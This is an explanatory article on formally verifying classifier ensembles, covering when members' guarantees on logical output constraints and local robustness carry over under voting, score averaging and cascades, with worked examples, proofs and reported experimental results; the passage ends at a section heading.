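# Formal Verification of Classifier Ensembles: When Members' Guarantees Carry Over to the Combined Risk Decision

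## What is proved about a single classifier, and what does combining several change?

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "fraudulent" or "legitimate" for a payment. An ensemble uses a fixed rule to combine the outputs of several classifiers, called its members, into one decision. Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system has a stated property. Most verification tools work on one model at a time, so an organisation that runs an ensemble may have a proof about every member but none about the combined decision it acts on. Whether the members' proofs imply anything about that decision depends on the property and the combining rule.

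### Classifiers and the rules that combine them

Most classifiers compute one or more numbers and then use them to choose a class. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) defines a classifier as a model that estimates a probability for each class and picks the class with the largest. With two classes, a single number is enough. In the two-class definition in *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026), the model outputs a score between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether the score exceeds a threshold. The label carries less information than the score. At a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same label, though 0.51 is much closer to the threshold.

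Take three risk classifiers, A, B and C. Each scores an incoming request between 0 and 1, and a score of 0.5 or more means "high risk". The operator wants one answer per request.

People usually run three classifiers instead of one because training is partly random. *Verification-Aided Deep Ensemble Selection* (Amir, Zelazny and colleagues, 2022) explains that a neural network's initial weights and the order in which it processes the training examples both affect which inputs it later gets wrong. Combining independently trained networks reduces the effect of this randomness, provided the members do not all fail on the same inputs. Ten networks that make identical mistakes in some region are no more robust there than one. Many products that look like a single model are already ensembles. A random forest, for instance, outputs the mean of many decision trees' predictions.

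The function that turns the members' outputs into the combined output is the aggregation rule. Three rules matter most here.

- Hard voting counts the members' labels, with equal or unequal weights, and returns the label with the largest total.
- Score averaging takes a weighted mean of the members' scores and then picks a label.
- A cascade runs the members in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that has a certificate at that input, meaning a proof that a stated property (usually robustness) holds there. If no member has one, the last member's answer stands.

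The choice of rule can decide the outcome. Suppose A scores a request at 0.9 while B and C both score it at 0.4. Equal-weight hard voting labels the request low risk, by two votes to one. Score averaging labels it high risk, because the mean score is about 0.57. The cascade's answer depends on which members have certificates. If A has none at this request and B has one, the cascade returns B's answer, which is low risk.

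Combinations like these are in commercial use. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a safeguard at the AI company Anthropic that screens conversations with a language model for attempts to extract dangerous information. A classifier that uses very little compute checks all traffic and passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines two classifiers. The paper calls this arrangement a cascade too, but there the word means escalation to a classifier that uses more compute, and the system doesn't use certificates.

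### What a verifier takes in and returns

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) contrasts testing, which checks one input, with verification, which covers every input in a specified region. Given a model f, a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the output, the verifier must decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. In practice it searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ(f(x)) is false. If the property is "A scores every request from a blocked account at 0.5 or more", the verifier looks for a request from a blocked account that A scores below 0.5. Finding one refutes the property, and showing that none can exist proves it.

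The third possible result is that the verifier reaches no answer. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (2025) reports that the verifier Marabou always reached a conclusion on a network with one layer of ten neurons. Larger models can take too long to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a run of 60,000 robustness queries on six image classifiers with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won that year's competition. Each query had a limit of 1,000 seconds, and 2,994 of them timed out. On the worst of the six models, 14 per cent of queries timed out.

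A verifier is sound if every property it certifies is true, and complete if it certifies every true property. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives nearly the same definitions. Meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet the other. For example, a program that searches for counterexamples for an hour and reports "proved" if it finds none is complete, because a true property has no counterexamples. But it is not sound, because it may miss a counterexample that a longer search would find.

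Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete. They replace exact values with ranges that are certain to contain them, a method *FAME* (2026) describes as abstract interpretation. Suppose a score equals 0.4 + u − v, where u and v are intermediate values that each lie between 0 and 0.2. Treating the two ranges separately puts the score between 0.2 and 0.6, so the verifier cannot prove that it stays below 0.5. If u and v are always equal, the score is always 0.4 and the property is true, but the verifier still returns "don't know". This matters for ensembles because a missing certificate is not evidence that a member lacks the property.

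Even a verifier based on a sound method can give wrong results if its code has bugs. Ladner and colleagues list incorrect results, or missing counterexamples, for eight of the thirteen tools in the 2026 competition, ranging from one for α,β-CROWN, which settled 3,164 instances, to 955 for an early prototype. A proof also usually applies to the model in exact arithmetic, whereas deployed models round their intermediate results. Computed from left to right in double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues used such differences to build networks that pass verification but misbehave in a particular hardware and software environment. An ensemble inherits this problem from its members under any aggregation rule.

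### Five kinds of property

*The CAISAR Platform* (2025) observes that verification research has concentrated on local robustness. Most work on verified ensembles has the same focus. Operators of risk classifiers also want other properties proved. The properties fall into five kinds, which differ in what the proof allows to vary.

A **constraint on one output** restricts the output at each input separately. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verify "plausibility of range", which requires every output to stay between stated bounds. The 2026 competition included an "if-then" version for a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft components. If the sensor readings are in certain ranges, the estimate must fall in an expected range. Classifier A's rule about blocked accounts is the same kind of property.

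A classifier F is **locally robust** at an input x, with radius ε, if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within distance ε of x. For A, this could mean that changing the amount requested by up to 1 per cent never alters the label of one particular request. The guarantee covers only that request, so the next one needs its own proof. The definition also needs a sensible measure of distance, which is hard to find for text. The competition's safeNLP benchmark turns a sentence and its paraphrases into lists of 30 numbers and draws the smallest box around them. The verifier must then show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The benchmark's designers suggest using such classifiers as filters in front of larger language systems.

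The usual summary figure is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs on which the classifier is correct and certified as locally robust. It is only an estimate for inputs outside the test set.

Local robustness fixes one input and varies the other, but some requirements leave both free. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, defines a model as monotone in a feature if, whenever x′ differs from x only by a higher value of that feature, the output at x′ is at least the output at x. So if A is monotone in the number of earlier violations on an account, one more violation never lowers A's score. Wurm notes that regulation imposes requirements of this form in credit scoring and insurance pricing. Fairness requirements can also relate any two inputs. In Bollig's example, a loan decision must be identical for any two applicants who differ only in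 sensitive features such as gender. A verifier can check such a property by running two copies of the model, with their inputs constrained to satisfy the relation in the property.

Monotonicity, as Wurm defines it, constrains the score, while Bollig's fairness condition constrains the label. This difference will matter once several members are involved.

**Stability under changed training data.** Here the input stays fixed and the training set varies. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, ask how many training labels an attacker could flip before the prediction for a given input might change. A poisoning certificate is a proof that the prediction stays the same when up to a stated number of training examples are corrupted. For classifier A, it might guarantee that retraining with any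 five or fewer labels altered would still produce a classifier that rates this request high risk. The proof therefore has to cover the learning algorithm as well as the finished model.

The last kind of guarantee is a **statistical rate**, for example that classifier A misses at most 2 per cent of the high-risk requests drawn from a stated distribution. It does not cover any single request, and it no longer applies if the distribution changes. If it is based on a sample, it holds only with a stated confidence. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani consider probabilistic guarantees plausible for uses that are not safety-critical, but want formal ones where a misclassification could cause severe harm.

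Whether a verified property carries over to an ensemble depends on the kind of property and how the aggregation rule treats it. Hard voting discards the members' scores and counts only their labels, so a property of the scores can carry over only if it also constrains the labels. The combined error rate depends on whether the members' errors fall on the same requests, which cannot be determined from their individual error rates alone.

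### The question in exact form

Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) formalized the question for local robustness in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*. Each member returns a label and a certificate at every input x. The certificate is 1 if the member's certifier proves local robustness at x with radius ε, which is the same for all members, and 0 otherwise. A member is sound if it is locally robust at that radius wherever its certificate is 1. The ensemble must return a combined label and a combined certificate.

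An aggregation rule is *query-access* if it computes the combined pair at x only from the members' pairs at x, without using their scores, internal weights or answers at neighbouring inputs. Hard voting and the cascade can both work this way, but score averaging cannot because it needs the scores. Mangal and colleagues class ensembles that average scores as white-box, and designers of such ensembles usually certify the whole ensemble as one large model. Query-access rules are attractive because they are modular. A could be a neural network, B a decision tree and C a model from an outside supplier, each with its own certifier.

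A rule is *soundness-preserving* if the combined classifier is sound for every possible choice of sound members. A single set of sound members that yields one false combined certificate disqualifies the rule, even if the rule would work for the members an operator actually has. A rule that always returned 0 as the combined certificate would be soundness-preserving but would never certify anything, so a good rule must also certify a worthwhile share of inputs.

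For local robustness, the central question is whether an aggregation rule that uses only the members' labels and certificates issues only true certificates whenever all the members' certificates are true. Suppose that, for some request, A returns "high risk" with a certificate, B returns "high risk" without one, and C returns "low risk" with one. Hard voting labels the request high risk. It is harder to decide whether the ensemble may also issue a certificate, because that would be a claim about every request within ε of this one, and the rule has only the members' outputs for this request.

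The same question applies to the other kinds of property, with the relevant guarantee in place of local robustness. For instance, if A, B and C are each monotone in earlier violations, must the combined decision be monotone too?

The guarantee may carry over unchanged. Mangal and colleagues prove that weighted voting preserves soundness, given a suitable condition for issuing the combined certificate. The guarantee may also carry over in a weaker form, with a smaller radius, fewer certified inputs or a looser bound. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives an example for error rates, in which a weighted majority vote can do worse than its average member but never has more than twice the average error. Or the guarantee may not carry over at all, as Mangal and colleagues prove for the cascade.

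That last result means only that the members' proofs are not enough to prove the property for the ensemble. A particular ensemble may still have the property, but proving it requires joint verification, which treats the members and the aggregation rule as one model. Amir and colleagues note that for k networks this model is roughly k times the size of a single member, and that verification becomes exponentially harder as size increases.

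## Which logical rules on outputs survive a vote or an average?

A constraint on one output is the easiest kind of property to track through an ensemble because it applies to each input separately, but a simple majority vote can still break it. Suppose A, B and C now each answer three yes/no questions about a request: does it concern a dangerous topic (T), does it ask for actionable detail (D), and is it high risk (H)? The operator's policy is that T and D together imply H. A verifier has proved that no member ever answers "yes" to both T and D but "no" to H. The ensemble takes a separate majority vote on each question.

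On one request the members answer as follows, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| | T | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Majority | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three members satisfy the policy. A outputs yes throughout, and B and C each output yes for only one of the two conditions, so the policy allows either output on H. The majority output violates the policy because it labels the request as having a dangerous topic and asking for actionable detail but not as high risk, a combination no member can produce.

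Courts face the same problem. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (Grandi, 2018) describes three judges who vote on whether there was a valid contract, whether the defendant broke it, and whether the defendant is liable, which requires both. In the table, a majority accepts each condition, but a majority also rejects liability. Social choice theorists, who study how groups combine individual judgments, call this the discursive dilemma and have worked out exactly which constraints avoid it.

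### What a majority vote preserves

In *Lifting Integrity Constraints in Binary Aggregation*, Grandi and Endriss (2013) use an example with the same structure, in which a group should act if two measurements both exceed a threshold. They ask when the combined output must satisfy a constraint that every individual output satisfies. They had posed this question for several simple classes of formula in an earlier conference paper, *Lifting Rationality Assumptions in Binary Aggregation* (2010), and a second conference paper followed in 2011.

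Whether a constraint survives depends on its logical form. A literal is a finding or its negation, such as "T" or "not T", and a clause joins literals with "or". Every constraint on yes/no findings is equivalent to a list of clauses that must all hold. With an odd number of voters, at least three, a majority vote on each finding preserves a constraint exactly when the constraint is equivalent to a list of clauses with at most two literals each.

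The operator's policy, "not T, or not D, or H", is a clause with three literals, and no list of shorter clauses is equivalent to it. "T implies H" and "not both T and D" have two literals each, so both are safe. A requirement that each request fall into exactly one of three categories is only partly safe. The vote can never select two categories, because each "not both" clause has two literals, but it selects none when each of three members picks a different category.

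One half of the proof is short. Suppose the combined output violates a clause with two literals, such as "not T, or H". Then a majority of members output yes for T and a majority output no for H. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member. That member outputs yes for T and no for H, so it violates the clause itself, which its certificate rules out.

The other half concerns constraints that no list of two-literal clauses can express. Any such constraint forbids some pattern of three or more findings that becomes permissible once any one of them is left open, such as (1, 1, 0) in the example. Suppose the members are split into three groups, any two of which form a majority, and each group departs from the pattern on a different finding. Each group's output is permissible, but on each finding at least two groups follow the pattern, so the majority vote reproduces it in full.

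The same result appears in other fields in different terms. Díaz, Kirousis and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmically Efficient Syntactic Characterization of Possibility Domains*, credit the three-voter version to the computer scientist Schaefer. *Impossibility Theorems and the Universal Algebraic Toolkit* (2015) gives an algebraic form, in which majority voting works if the set of permissible outputs is "2-decomposable", which roughly means that checking the findings two at a time is enough to tell whether an output is permissible.

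The word "equivalent" in the theorem allows operators to add a stronger constraint to the policy. If the members also satisfy "T implies H", the vote preserves that constraint, and the original policy follows from it. However, every request on a dangerous topic then counts as high risk, including a history student's question about chemical weapons.

### Why a theorem about voters applies to classifiers

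The proof holds for any voters, so it also applies to classifiers. For any given request, each member's answer is a ballot, and the certificates guarantee that every ballot obeys the constraint. The theorem covers all combinations of such ballots, so the combined answer obeys the constraint too. Local robustness needs a separate argument because it compares answers at different inputs, while this reasoning considers one request at a time.

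The combined guarantee covers only requests for which every member has a certificate. Suppose the constraint is "T implies H" and C has no certificate. If A answers yes to both questions, B answers no to both, and C answers yes to T and no to H, then A and C form a majority for T, while B and C form a majority against H, so the combined output violates the constraint.

As with the cascade, a particular ensemble may still satisfy the rule despite the negative half of the theorem. A, B and C might never produce the offending combination on a real request, but proving that requires verifying them jointly.

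Adding members does not reliably prevent inconsistent results either. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, study the median, which for yes/no answers is the same as the majority. They prove that the chance of an inconsistent result tends to zero as the group grows, if the members' judgments are independent given the truth and each member is more likely right than wrong on every issue. They call these assumptions very unrealistic, partly because people rely on shared evidence. Classifiers trained on overlapping data have the same problem.

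### Weights, ties and quotas

The overlap argument also works for weighted votes. If members with more than half of the total weight say yes to T, and members with more than half say no to H, the two groups must share a member. Two-literal clauses therefore survive any weighted majority vote that cannot tie, provided the weights are the same for every finding. If T and H have different weights, the two groups may not overlap. Suppose A counts three times as much as B or C on T, but all three count equally on H. If A says yes to both and B and C say no to both, the ensemble says yes to T and no to H.

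Unequal weights rarely preserve longer clauses. If one member holds more than half of the weight, the ensemble always gives that member's output, so every constraint still holds. Otherwise, one can always split the members into three groups that each hold less than half of the weight, and the construction from the proof still works.

Ties can violate even a two-literal clause. Suppose findings X and Y must not both hold, and one of two members votes yes only on X while the other votes yes only on Y. An ensemble that treats a tie as "yes" accepts both. Grandi and Endriss show that treating ties as "yes" preserves clauses of the form "X or Y", while treating them as "no" preserves "not both X and Y". Both conventions preserve implications such as "X implies Y". A cautious operator who resolves ties towards an alarm should therefore check the constraints that forbid two alarms together.

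A higher quota, the number of yes votes a finding needs, can protect longer clauses. Suppose each of n members is certified never to accept all of k findings at once, and each finding has quota q. If all k findings pass, at most n − q members rejected each one, so at most k(n − q) members rejected any of them. When k(n − q) is less than n, at least one member must have accepted all k, contrary to its certificate. The quota therefore has to exceed (k − 1)/k of the members, which is half for two findings, two-thirds for three and three-quarters for four.

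For the operator's policy, the count runs as follows. If at least q_T members say yes to T and at least q_D say yes to D, then at least q_T + q_D − n say yes to both, and all of these also say yes to H. The policy survives whenever the quota for H is no larger than that number:

q_H ≤ q_T + q_D − n

Grandi and Endriss's general theorem on quotas implies that this condition is also necessary, except when a quota is so extreme that it fixes the answer in advance. With nine members and majorities of five on T and D, the right-hand side is 1, so a single vote must be enough to accept H. One member's false alarm on H then becomes a false alarm for the whole ensemble. An operator who wants a majority of five on H must raise the other two quotas to seven. If all three findings use the same quota, that quota must require unanimity.

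In the opening example, unanimity returns "no" on all three findings, although two of the three members flagged a dangerous topic and two flagged actionable detail. Unanimity also doesn't preserve every constraint. With nine members, "at least one of these three categories applies" needs a quota of at most three votes, while "not all three apply" needs a quota of at least seven. Grandi and Endriss prove that with three or more members, no choice of quotas preserves every three-literal clause.

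### Scores and convex sets

Suppose each member now gives each finding a score between 0 and 1, so that its output is a point in space, and the ensemble takes a weighted mean of these points, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A set of points is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Averaging preserves every constraint whose permissible outputs form a convex set, because any weighted mean of points in a convex set stays in the set. If the set is not convex, some line segment between two permissible outputs leaves it, so an average with suitable weights violates the constraint.

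Bounds and linear inequalities define convex sets, so the range checks that Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani verify carry over to an average. The aircraft constraint from the 2026 competition also carries over, although it is conditional, because its condition concerns the sensor readings, which are the same for all members, and for given readings the estimate only has to stay in an interval.

Combining members can more easily break conditions on the outputs themselves. One example is the either-or constraint "the score for T is at most 0.2, or the score for H is at least 0.8". A member that scores T at 0.2 and H at 0 satisfies it, and so does a member that scores T at 1 and H at 0.8. Their average scores are 0.6 for T and 0.4 for H, which satisfy neither condition.

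A rule that one output is the product of two others can also fail under averaging, which matters wherever a risk score is likelihood times severity. In Dietrich and List's economic example, three experts estimate output per worker, the number of workers and GDP, and each expert's GDP figure is the product of the other two. The average estimates are 103,000 euros and 30 million workers, which multiply to 3,090 billion euros, but the average GDP estimate is about 3,016 billion. The medians don't match either, at 2,756 billion against 2,900 billion.

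The operator's policy has a convex counterpart. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* uses Łukasiewicz logic, which extends "and" and "implies" to scores: "P and Q" gets the value P + Q − 1, or 0 if that is negative, and an implication is fully true when its conclusion scores at least as high as its condition. In the formulas that *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (2017) lists, "T and D imply H" is fully true exactly when

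H ≥ T + D − 1

For scores of 0 and 1, the inequality H ≥ T + D − 1 is equivalent to the original policy, and averaging preserves it because it is linear. In the opening example, the averages are 2/3 for T, 2/3 for D and 1/3 for H, so the two sides are equal: 1/3 = 2/3 + 2/3 − 1.

The operator then applies a threshold of 0.5 to get labels. T and D pass but H does not, so the ensemble again outputs (1, 1, 0). Averaging preserved the inequality, but the inequality is too weak to ensure that the labels follow the policy. Even a single classifier with scores of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.4 satisfies the inequality and breaks the policy after thresholding.

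*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) uses a stricter condition, that H must score at least as high as the smaller of T and D. This guarantees the policy at any threshold, but the permitted scores no longer form a convex set. All three members in the example meet the condition, while their average has 1/3 for H and 2/3 for the smaller of T and D. No condition that permits the three members' outputs can both be convex and guarantee the policy, because a convex condition would also permit their average, which thresholding turns into the forbidden output.

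Different thresholds help. If T and D each need an average of at least 0.75, the inequality guarantees that H averages at least 0.5 whenever both pass, so a threshold of 0.5 for H is safe. The quotas required roughly the same proportions, and the drawback is similar too, since the ensemble reports fewer dangerous topics and fewer requests for detail.

The median is less sensitive than the mean to one extreme score, but it does not preserve even the inequality. In the example, the medians are 1, 1 and 0, which violate it.

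If the members' scores are consistent probabilities, their weighted average is also consistent, because such sets of scores are convex. *Consensus in Motion* (2025) proves that, for sufficiently rich sets of linked propositions, any rule that combines probabilities one proposition at a time, respects consensus and produces consistent probabilities must be a weighted average. An operator who uses such a rule still has to deal with the threshold.

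### Computing the conclusion after the vote

The usual repair is for the ensemble to vote on T and D and compute H from the results, instead of voting on H. In the example, T and D both pass, so H is "yes" and the policy holds. The policy would hold whatever the members output, so they no longer need certificates for this constraint.

The drawback is that H can contradict most of the members. Two of the three classified the request as not high risk, but the ensemble classifies it as high risk. If H means exactly "T and D", the disagreement can only go in this direction. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) points out that whenever a direct vote accepts the conclusion, a vote on the premises accepts it too, since everyone who accepts the conclusion also accepts both premises. The repair can therefore add alarms but never remove them. This is probably the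 better way to err for a safety screen, though people have to deal with the extra alarms.

The operator's policy does not fully define H, because a request can be high risk for other reasons, such as coming from a blocked account. If all three members answer (0, 0, 1), computing H from T and D alone would change their unanimous "yes" on H to "no". It is safer to keep the vote on H and change the result to "yes" when T and D both pass. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz do the equivalent for scores with a final neural network layer that raises H to the smaller of T and D whenever H is lower. Placed after the averaging step, this layer would raise H from 1/3 to 2/3 in the example.

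A network trained together with the constraint layer did better on 16 benchmarks than standard classifiers with the constraints applied afterwards. In an ensemble of already trained members, the layer is added after training, so an operator should measure its effect on accuracy.

The result also depends on which variables are chosen as premises. If the ensemble votes on T and H instead, it gets "yes" and "no", and the policy then forces D to "no", so the same ballots produce no alarm. Dietrich and List regard this sensitivity as the main weakness of the approach when no variable is clearly more basic than the others. The choice is easier for a risk screen, because T and D describe the request and H is a judgment based on them.

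Another repair is to return one member's complete output, where the chosen member may differ from input to input. Grandi and Endriss prove that only aggregation rules of this type preserve every constraint. The cascade is one such rule because it always returns some member's answer unchanged. It therefore preserves every logical constraint that all its members satisfy, though it does not preserve local robustness.

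Operators could also use the output of the most representative member. *Lifting Integrity Constraints* (Endriss, 2015) describes two versions of this rule. The first picks the output closest to the majority result, and the second picks the output with the smallest total distance to all the others. Distance is the number of findings on which two outputs differ. In the opening example, both versions end in a three-way tie, so the tie-break decides whether there is an alarm. In an example with 21 voters and six issues, the first version selects a ballot that only one voter cast.

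Some compromise of this kind is unavoidable. Dietrich and List prove that when a constraint links three or more issues in a way that does not reduce to pairs, no aggregation rule has all of the following features:

- It accepts any consistent individual outputs and returns a consistent result.
- It treats all members alike, and it is neutral between any two outputs over which they are divided.
- It decides each issue only from the members' answers on that issue.
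- Its result stays the same if one more member comes to agree with it.

An ensemble no longer decides each issue separately if it computes H from T and D or picks a representative member. Setting different quotas for different issues violates neutrality, and giving one member more than half of the weight treats the members unequally.

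## Is a vote among robust classifiers robust, and is a cascade?

A cascade does not preserve local robustness, even though it preserves every logical constraint. Weighted voting can break a logical constraint with three literals, but it preserves local robustness if the ensemble issues certificates under the right condition.

### When a vote earns a certificate

Let the members' weights add up to 1. Certificates play no part in choosing the winning label. They decide only whether the ensemble may issue a certificate of its own. Mangal and colleagues require that, for every rival label,

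certified votes for the winner > all uncertified votes + certified votes for the rival

A certified vote is the weight of a member that has a certificate at that input. All other votes are uncertified, including any that went to the winner. A member without a certificate might return a different label at a nearby input, so the condition allows for the worst case, in which every such member switches to the same rival.

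Suppose A, B and C have weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. On one request, A and B return "high risk" with certificates and C returns "low risk" without one. The certified votes for "high risk" total 0.75 and the uncertified votes total 0.25, so the ensemble may issue a certificate. If B loses its certificate, the certified votes fall to 0.40 and the uncertified votes rise to 0.60. The ensemble still returns "high risk", with 0.75 of the vote, but without a certificate. Withholding the certificate is correct because B might return "low risk" at some input within ε, and "low risk" could then win by 0.60 to 0.40.

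With only two labels, the condition is that the certified votes for the winner exceed half of the total. With more labels, less than half can be enough. For example, if five members with equal votes all return certified labels, two of them "fraud" and the other three each a different label, no rival to "fraud" can get more than one vote anywhere within ε.

This is less demanding than the requirement for logical constraints, where a single member without a certificate could break the combined guarantee.

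### The proof, line by line

Let x be an input at which the ensemble returns "high risk" with a certificate, and let x′ be any other input within ε of x. Let C(j) be the certified votes for label j at x, U the uncertified votes at x, and V′(j) the total votes for j at x′, certified or not.

1. C(high) > U + C(j) for every rival j. This is the condition for the certificate.
2. V′(high) ≥ C(high). Every member behind C(high) has a true certificate at x, so it returns "high risk" at x′ as well. It may have no certificate at x′, but the vote counts labels, so this doesn't matter.
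3. V′(j) ≤ U + C(j). A vote for j at x′ can come from a member that had no certificate at x, or from one that had a certificate for j. Members with certificates for any other label still return that label.
4. Therefore V′(high) ≥ C(high) > U + C(j) ≥ V′(j).

"High risk" beats every rival at x′, and x′ could have been any input within ε, so the combined certificate is true.

Lines 2 and 3 rely on the members' certificates being true. In the example with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a bug in B's certifier could make the combined certificate false even if A's and C's certifiers have no bugs.

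Apart from ties, no looser condition would work for a rule that uses only labels and certificates. When the condition fails, one can always construct sound members that produce the same outputs at x but whose uncertified votes all go to one rival at x′. The actual members' weak spots might lie in different directions, so that no single x′ changes two labels at once, but only joint verification can establish this.

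### Certificates with different radii and distances

Many certifiers report the largest radius they can prove. We can then apply the voting condition at any radius r by counting a member as certified if its own radius is at least r.

Suppose three members with equal votes all return "high risk", with certified radii of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. At r = 0.2, two of the three are still certified, which guarantees a majority for "high risk". At any larger r, at most one is certified, so the majority is no longer guaranteed. The ensemble's certified radius is therefore 0.2, the median of the three.

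With two labels and unequal weights, the combined radius depends on the members that agree with the winner. Their weights are added in order of radius, from largest to smallest, and the combined radius is that of the member whose weight brings the total above one half. If the total never exceeds one half, the ensemble has no certificate. A member with more than half of the weight always determines the radius by itself.

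Disagreement among members can shrink the combined radius. If the member with radius 0.3 returns "low risk" instead, the vote's outcome depends on both of the others, and the radius falls to 0.1.

All of this assumes that the members' radii mean the same thing. The proof concerns a single input x′, and every certificate the vote relies on must cover it, so the members have to match in three respects.

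Robustness certificates for image classifiers often measure a change to an image by either the largest change to any one pixel or the Euclidean distance, which combines the changes to all pixels. In a 784-pixel image, changing every pixel by 0.1 produces a Euclidean distance of 2.8. A certificate with a Euclidean radius of 0.1 therefore guarantees the label only against changes of up to about 0.0036 per pixel when all pixels can change at once. A certificate that covers changes of up to 0.1 to every pixel also guarantees a Euclidean radius of 0.1, because a change of that Euclidean length cannot alter any pixel by more than 0.1.

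Some of the networks that Mangal and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, first preprocess each image by dividing its pixel values by 0.225. This turns a change of 2/255 in the original image, about 0.008, into one of about 0.035, so the experimenters had to rescale the radius to match. An operator who compared one member's original radius with another's rescaled radius would be wrong by a factor of more than four.

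Members' certificates may cover different sets of inputs. If A's certificate covers changes to the amount requested, and B's covers changes to the amount and to the age of the account, a combined certificate that needs both members holds only for changes to the amount.

Some certificates also hold only with a stated confidence. If a vote relies on three certificates that each have a 1 per cent chance of being false, the combined certificate has up to a 3 per cent chance of being false.

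### How much a vote can certify

Mangal and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a vote certifies many more inputs than any one member. Three members are each correct and certified on 50 of 100 test inputs. The first covers inputs 1 to 50, the second 26 to 75, and the third 1 to 25 and 51 to 75. Exactly two members cover each of the first 75 inputs, so the vote has a certified robust accuracy of 75 per cent.

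No arrangement of three such members can exceed 75 per cent, because they have 150 certified answers between them and each input needs two. If all three cover the same 25 inputs and each covers a separate 25 of the remainder, the vote is correct and certified on only 25 per cent. With the same individual figures, the ensemble's certified robust accuracy can therefore be anywhere between 25 and 75 per cent.

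Mangal and colleagues found no gain from voting in their experiments. They trained three networks on the same data, differing only in the randomness of training. On MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, an equal vote had a certified robust accuracy of 95.56 per cent at a radius of 0.1 per pixel, against 95.61 per cent for the best member. On CIFAR-10, with a Euclidean radius of 36/255, the vote had a certified robust accuracy of 37.07 per cent, against 46.05 per cent for the best member, although its ordinary accuracy was three points higher. Mangal and colleagues attributed the lack of improvement to members that were too similar. Voting also performed very badly when members were too different, because each network had trained only on inputs that earlier ones could not certify.

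### Why the cascade fails

A cascade of robust classifiers is not always robust, even though it seems to avoid this problem by needing only one certificate per input. Mangal and colleagues' counterexample has two members and is easy to reproduce with a single number as the input.

Let A and B classify payments by amount, and let ε be €10. A returns "low risk" up to €100 and "high risk" above. B returns "low risk" below €80 and "high risk" from €80 upwards. Each issues a certificate exactly when its label is the same for every amount within €10 of the payment, so both are sound. The cascade runs A first.

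| Amount | A | B | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| €95 | low, no certificate | high, certificate | high, certificate |
| €88 | low, certificate | high, no certificate | low, certificate |

At €95, A has no certificate because its label changes just above €100. B has one, so the cascade returns B's label, "high risk", and issues a certificate. At €88, A's label is the same for every amount within €10, so A has a certificate and the cascade returns A's label, "low risk". The two amounts are €7 apart, so the cascade's certificate at €95 is false, even though every certificate from A and B in the table is true.

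A certificate for B's label doesn't guarantee the cascade's label. B's certificate at €95 guarantees that B still returns "high risk" for any amount within €10, but not that the cascade still uses B's answer. That depends on whether A has a certificate at the nearby amount, which A's output at €95 doesn't determine.

In this example, the cascade issues a certificate at every amount, although its label changes just above €90. Its certificates for amounts above €80 and up to €100 are all false. An equal vote between A and B would withhold the certificate at both amounts in the table, because one of the two classifiers has no certificate at each.

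### False certificates in practice

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) introduced certified cascades to improve the provable robustness of image classifiers. Mangal and colleagues searched fifteen of these cascades, with two to seven members each, for counterexamples to their certificates. The table gives five of the results, in per cent. The second column is the certified robust accuracy that each cascade would have if all its certificates were true.

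| Data and radius | Correct and certified | Share of these with a counterexample | Correct and robust, at most | Best member, correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 96.33 | 88.71 | 11.17 | 95.54 |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 65.41 | 88.87 | 7.67 | 56.21 |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.58 | 75.58 | 44.72 | 43.46 | 43.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 per pixel | 64.87 | 10.47 | 58.15 | 52.65 |
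| CIFAR-10, Euclidean 36/255 | 58.72 | 2.70 | 57.17 | 50.26 |

The cascade in the first row was robust on at most 11.17 per cent of the test images, so the additional members removed most of the robustness that the best member had alone. The row appears to show them adding 0.8 percentage points.

The figures in the fourth column are upper limits because the search can miss counterexamples. A slower search on the cascade in the second row lowered its figure from 7.67 to 4.93 per cent.

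Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade is almost always less robust than its best member is certified to be. Their results establish this for only seven of the fifteen cascades, all on MNIST. For the other eight, including every CIFAR-10 cascade, the upper limit on the cascade's robust accuracy is above the best member's certified accuracy, so the results do not show which is higher. All fifteen cascades issued some false certificates, at rates between 2.70 and 17.67 per cent on CIFAR-10.

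Mangal and colleagues obtained these results in 2022 and presented them at a machine learning conference in 2023. The networks date from 2018 and are small by current standards. The rates would probably differ for other models, but the proof that the cascade is not soundness-preserving does not depend on network size.

### Making the choice of member safe

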